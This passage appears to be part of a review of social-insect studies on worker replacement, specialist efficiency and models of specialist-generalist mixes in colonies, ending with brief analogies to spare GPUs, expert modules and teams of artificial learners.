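At first, other workers replaced the lost brood carriers. Only about 6 per cent of workers carried brood in a session on the first day, yet the groups that lost their carriers did not fall clearly behind until the fifth day. By the tenth day, all six of these groups had had at least one session in which no ant carried brood. They had lost an average of 37 per cent of their workers (range 15 to 62 per cent) before carrying stopped. The comparison groups lost just as many workers but moved their brood faster as the days went by, so the failure came from losing particular workers rather than from having fewer workers.

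In the comparison groups, 36 per cent of workers carried brood at least once during the experiment, almost the same as the share the researchers removed from the other groups before carrying stopped. The colonies therefore seem to have had about six times as many possible carriers as were at work in one session, and no substitutes beyond those. When the researchers returned the removed ants, carrying resumed the same day, and 92 per cent of the carriers were ants that had carried brood before.

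McGregor and colleagues suggest that these colonies rarely need more substitutes. Most carriers are nurses, which stay inside the nest, where few workers die, and temperatures in southern Florida are stable. Replacement might also take longer than ten days.

Colonies of a different ant species replaced their lost workers. In *Who needs 'lazy' workers?*, Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus (2017) filmed 1,307 workers in 20 colonies. They removed the most active fifth of workers from five colonies, the least active fifth from nine, and a random fifth from six.

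Before the most active workers were removed, ants in those colonies spent an average of 18 per cent of their time on tasks such as foraging and brood care, while the workers that were later removed spent 42 per cent. Without replacement, the average would have dropped to about 12 per cent. Within a week the average was back near its old level, mainly because ants that had been idle or wandering took up work. Colonies that lost their most idle workers did not replace them. The evidence for replacement comes from only five colonies, and the researchers measured time spent working, not how well the brood did.

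The two results conflict less than they seem to. Charbonneau and colleagues removed a fifth of the workers once, while McGregor and colleagues kept removing carriers until no more came forward. A colony can have enough substitutes to cover the smaller loss but not the larger one.

When honeybee colonies lose their foragers, young nurses mature early and replace them, according to *Spatial fidelity of workers predicts collective response to disturbance*. McGregor and colleagues, however, cite two ant species in which no workers replaced lost foragers. Garrison, Kleineidam and Weidenmüller (2018) found in *Behavioral flexibility promotes collective consistency in a social insect* that a steady share of the bees in heat-stressed bumblebee colonies fanned to cool the group. Different bees fanned each time, so cooling did not depend on any particular bee.

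### Are specialists better at their work?

In the carpenter ants, workers that often carried brood were no faster at it than workers that did so occasionally, so greater speed did not make up for any difficulty in replacing them.

Dornhaus (2008), in *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant*, tested the assumption that specialists are more efficient on four tasks: moving brood to a new nest, fetching honey solution, fetching dead flies, and collecting sand grains for a wall. Dornhaus marked and filmed 1,142 ants in 11 colonies, measuring each ant's specialisation in a task as the share of its trips spent on that task, and its efficiency by the average length of its first two trips.

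The slowest brood trip took more than 40 times as long as the fastest, but specialisation did not explain the differences in speed. Although specialists did most of the work, they were slower at collecting sand, and specialisation had no clear relationship with speed in the other three tasks.

More than half of the marked ants did none of the four tasks, so the comparisons used between 29 and 179 ants per task. Two trips also give only a rough measure of an ant's ability. An ant's first trip clearly predicted the length of its second only in the brood-moving task, so the study could have missed a small advantage for specialists in the other tasks.

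Santoro, Hartley and Lester (2019), in *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, had much longer records. They fitted common wasps from three colonies with radio tags and filmed the liquid, wood pulp or meat the wasps brought home. The main analysis covered 848 foragers. A wasp counted as more specialised the more its mix of loads differed from its colony's.

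Specialists made fewer trips per day in two of the three colonies, and their trips were longer in one. Their lives were also 6 per cent shorter, although they did not spend more time outside the nest. The effects on work were small. In the two colonies where specialists made fewer trips, specialisation explained about 2 and 3 per cent of the variation.

Chance may account for part of the result, because the analysis included wasps with as few as nine recorded loads. A generalist's first nine loads can easily look lopsided, even though its first hundred will be close to the colony's mix. So wasps that made few trips or died early would tend to look more specialised than they were. The study is good evidence against a large advantage for specialists, but weaker evidence that specialising does harm.

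Specialised workers are clearly better at their tasks when their bodies differ from those of other workers. In the ant *Pheidole dentata*, large workers called majors attack intruders while the smaller workers retreat, and McGregor and colleagues report that majors win more of their fights. In some *Cephalotes* species, majors block the nest entrance with their plate-shaped heads. Dornhaus notes that majors can be good at transport, defence or storing food but are bad at brood care.

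Most ant genera lack workers with specialised body types. Dornhaus puts the share of genera that have them at under 15 per cent, and *Randomness as a driver of inactivity in social groups* puts it at around 30 per cent. *Task syndromes*, a review of task allocation in animal groups, reports that some of these specialised workers can switch tasks for a time.

Specialisation may help a colony without making any worker faster at a task. Adam Smith also credited the division of labour with saving the time lost in switching between tasks. Dornhaus's measure of single trips would not detect that saving.

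### Specialists under attack

The experiments so far compared workers within a colony, but Jongepier and Foitzik (2016), in *Fitness costs of worker specialisation for ant societies*, compared whole colonies. They observed 3,842 workers and used their behaviour to assemble 102 colonies, each made up of either specialists or all-rounders. They then exposed the colonies to slave-making ants, which steal brood and often kill adult workers and the queen.

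When slave-making ants raided them, colonies of specialists lost almost 80 per cent of their brood, while colonies of all-rounders lost less than half, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Division of labor among social insects* (2016). Wild colonies near slave-makers are also less specialised than those elsewhere. The researchers, Jongepier and Foitzik, think specialists have trouble switching tasks. A raid kills workers and also creates a sudden need for defence, so the experiment does not separate the effect of losing specialists from the effect of having too few workers on defence.

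### When a mixture works best

Ito and Higginson (2025), in *Specialism and generalism in social animals in variable environments*, modelled a colony with two tasks, A and B. Each worker has a position p between 0, a pure B specialist, and 1, a pure A specialist. Its abilities are

ability at A = p^α and ability at B = (1 − p)^α.

If α is 0.5, a generalist midway between the two specialisms has an ability of 0.71 at each task. Two such generalists working on the same task do 1.41 units of work, more than a pair with one specialist for each task could do on it. If α is 1 or more, a generalist's ability at each task is at most 0.5, and the colony does best with specialists alone.

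Suppose ten workers face ten units of work a day and α is 0.5. The table shows how much they finish if the colony assigns them as well as possible. The partial specialists have an ability of 0.84 at one task and 0.55 at the other.

| Team | 5 units of A, 5 of B | 7 of A, 3 of B | 10 of A, none of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five specialists for each task | 10.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Three specialists for each task and four generalists | 8.8 | 8.8 | 5.8 |
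| Five partial specialists for each task | 8.4 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| Ten generalists | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Ito and Higginson looked for the team that left the least work undone on average. When the demand for each task varied, the best team depended on how much it varied and on the total amount of work:

- Specialists were best when there was a lot of work and the balance between the tasks was stable.
- Generalists were best when there was a lot of work and the balance swung widely, or when there was so little work that even generalists could finish it.
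- In between, a mixture of specialists and generalists suited fairly stable conditions, and partial specialists suited more variable ones.

Changes in task difficulty had a different effect. For example, if a predator makes one kind of food slow to collect, half the colony may be enough for the easy task, while the hard one needs the most able workers available. With a moderate amount of work, specialists could then be best even in very variable conditions.

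Staps and Tarnita (2022), in *When being flexible matters*, asked when a colony should reassign its workers. In their model, each of two tasks adds to a stock that slowly runs down, and the colony's success is the average product of the two stocks. Reassignment benefits the colony if workers can respond before conditions change again, and if the stock from a neglected task lasts until they return to it. Desert harvester ants meet both criteria, because they adjust their foraging within minutes to humidity that varies from day to day, and their stored seeds last for months.

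The model could also explain why some specialists are no better at their work. If half the workers specialise in one task because specialising makes them more productive, the rest may have to spend all their time on the other task without gaining any skill at it. The best colony may also keep up to a quarter of its workers idle, if idle workers can take up a task faster than busy workers can switch to it.

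Neither model includes the sudden loss of workers, which Staps and Tarnita leave to future research, but the table can be extended to cover it. Suppose all five A specialists die on a day with five units of each task. The five B specialists finish five units of B and none of A. If half of the ten generalists die instead, the other five finish about 1.8 units of each, or 3.5 in total. The specialists do better if work on one task can make up for a shortfall in the other, as Ito and Higginson assume. If the colony needs both tasks, as in Staps and Tarnita's model, the generalists do better, because the product of the specialists' two outputs is zero.

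### From colonies to artificial learners

Colonies keep far more spare workers than most artificial systems do. Charbonneau and colleagues report that 50 to 70 per cent of social insect workers are inactive at any time, whereas temporary, standby and similar workers make up about 7 to 11 per cent of the labour force in the countries they cite. Few developers would leave half their GPUs idle. Software agents need fewer spares because a program can copy them on demand or change their roles with new instructions. An expert module is harder to reassign, like an ant with a plate-shaped head, because it needs further training to do different work.

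*Dynamic workforce modulation and foraging efficiency in Eusocial insect colonies* points out that each worker becomes less important as a colony grows. In small animal groups, generalists may be more useful because few others are available, according to *Task allocation in a cooperative breeder reflects current needs, not early-life experience*. A team of five agents has more in common with these groups than with a large colony.

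Natural selection also gives the workers in a colony a common purpose, which artificial systems may lack. Most workers leave few or no offspring, so their genes spread mainly through the colony's success. Machines owned by one company can also serve a single goal, but paid participants in an open training run may gain by cheating the others. Even in colonies, selection produces substitutes only for losses that were common enough to matter, which would explain why the carpenter ants had so few substitutes outside their usual pool of carriers. An artificial team that has never lost a member in training has had no comparable pressure to learn to cope with a loss.

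The removal experiments provide little evidence about corrupted learners, because a missing ant cannot mislead the others. McGregor and colleagues made one observation that is relevant to how false information might spread. They found that 87 per cent of brood carriers had visited the warm strip themselves before they started carrying, and that meeting an ant that had been there made no difference to when they began. An ant that relies on its own visits, like a learner that trains alone, is hard to mislead but gains nothing from what others find.
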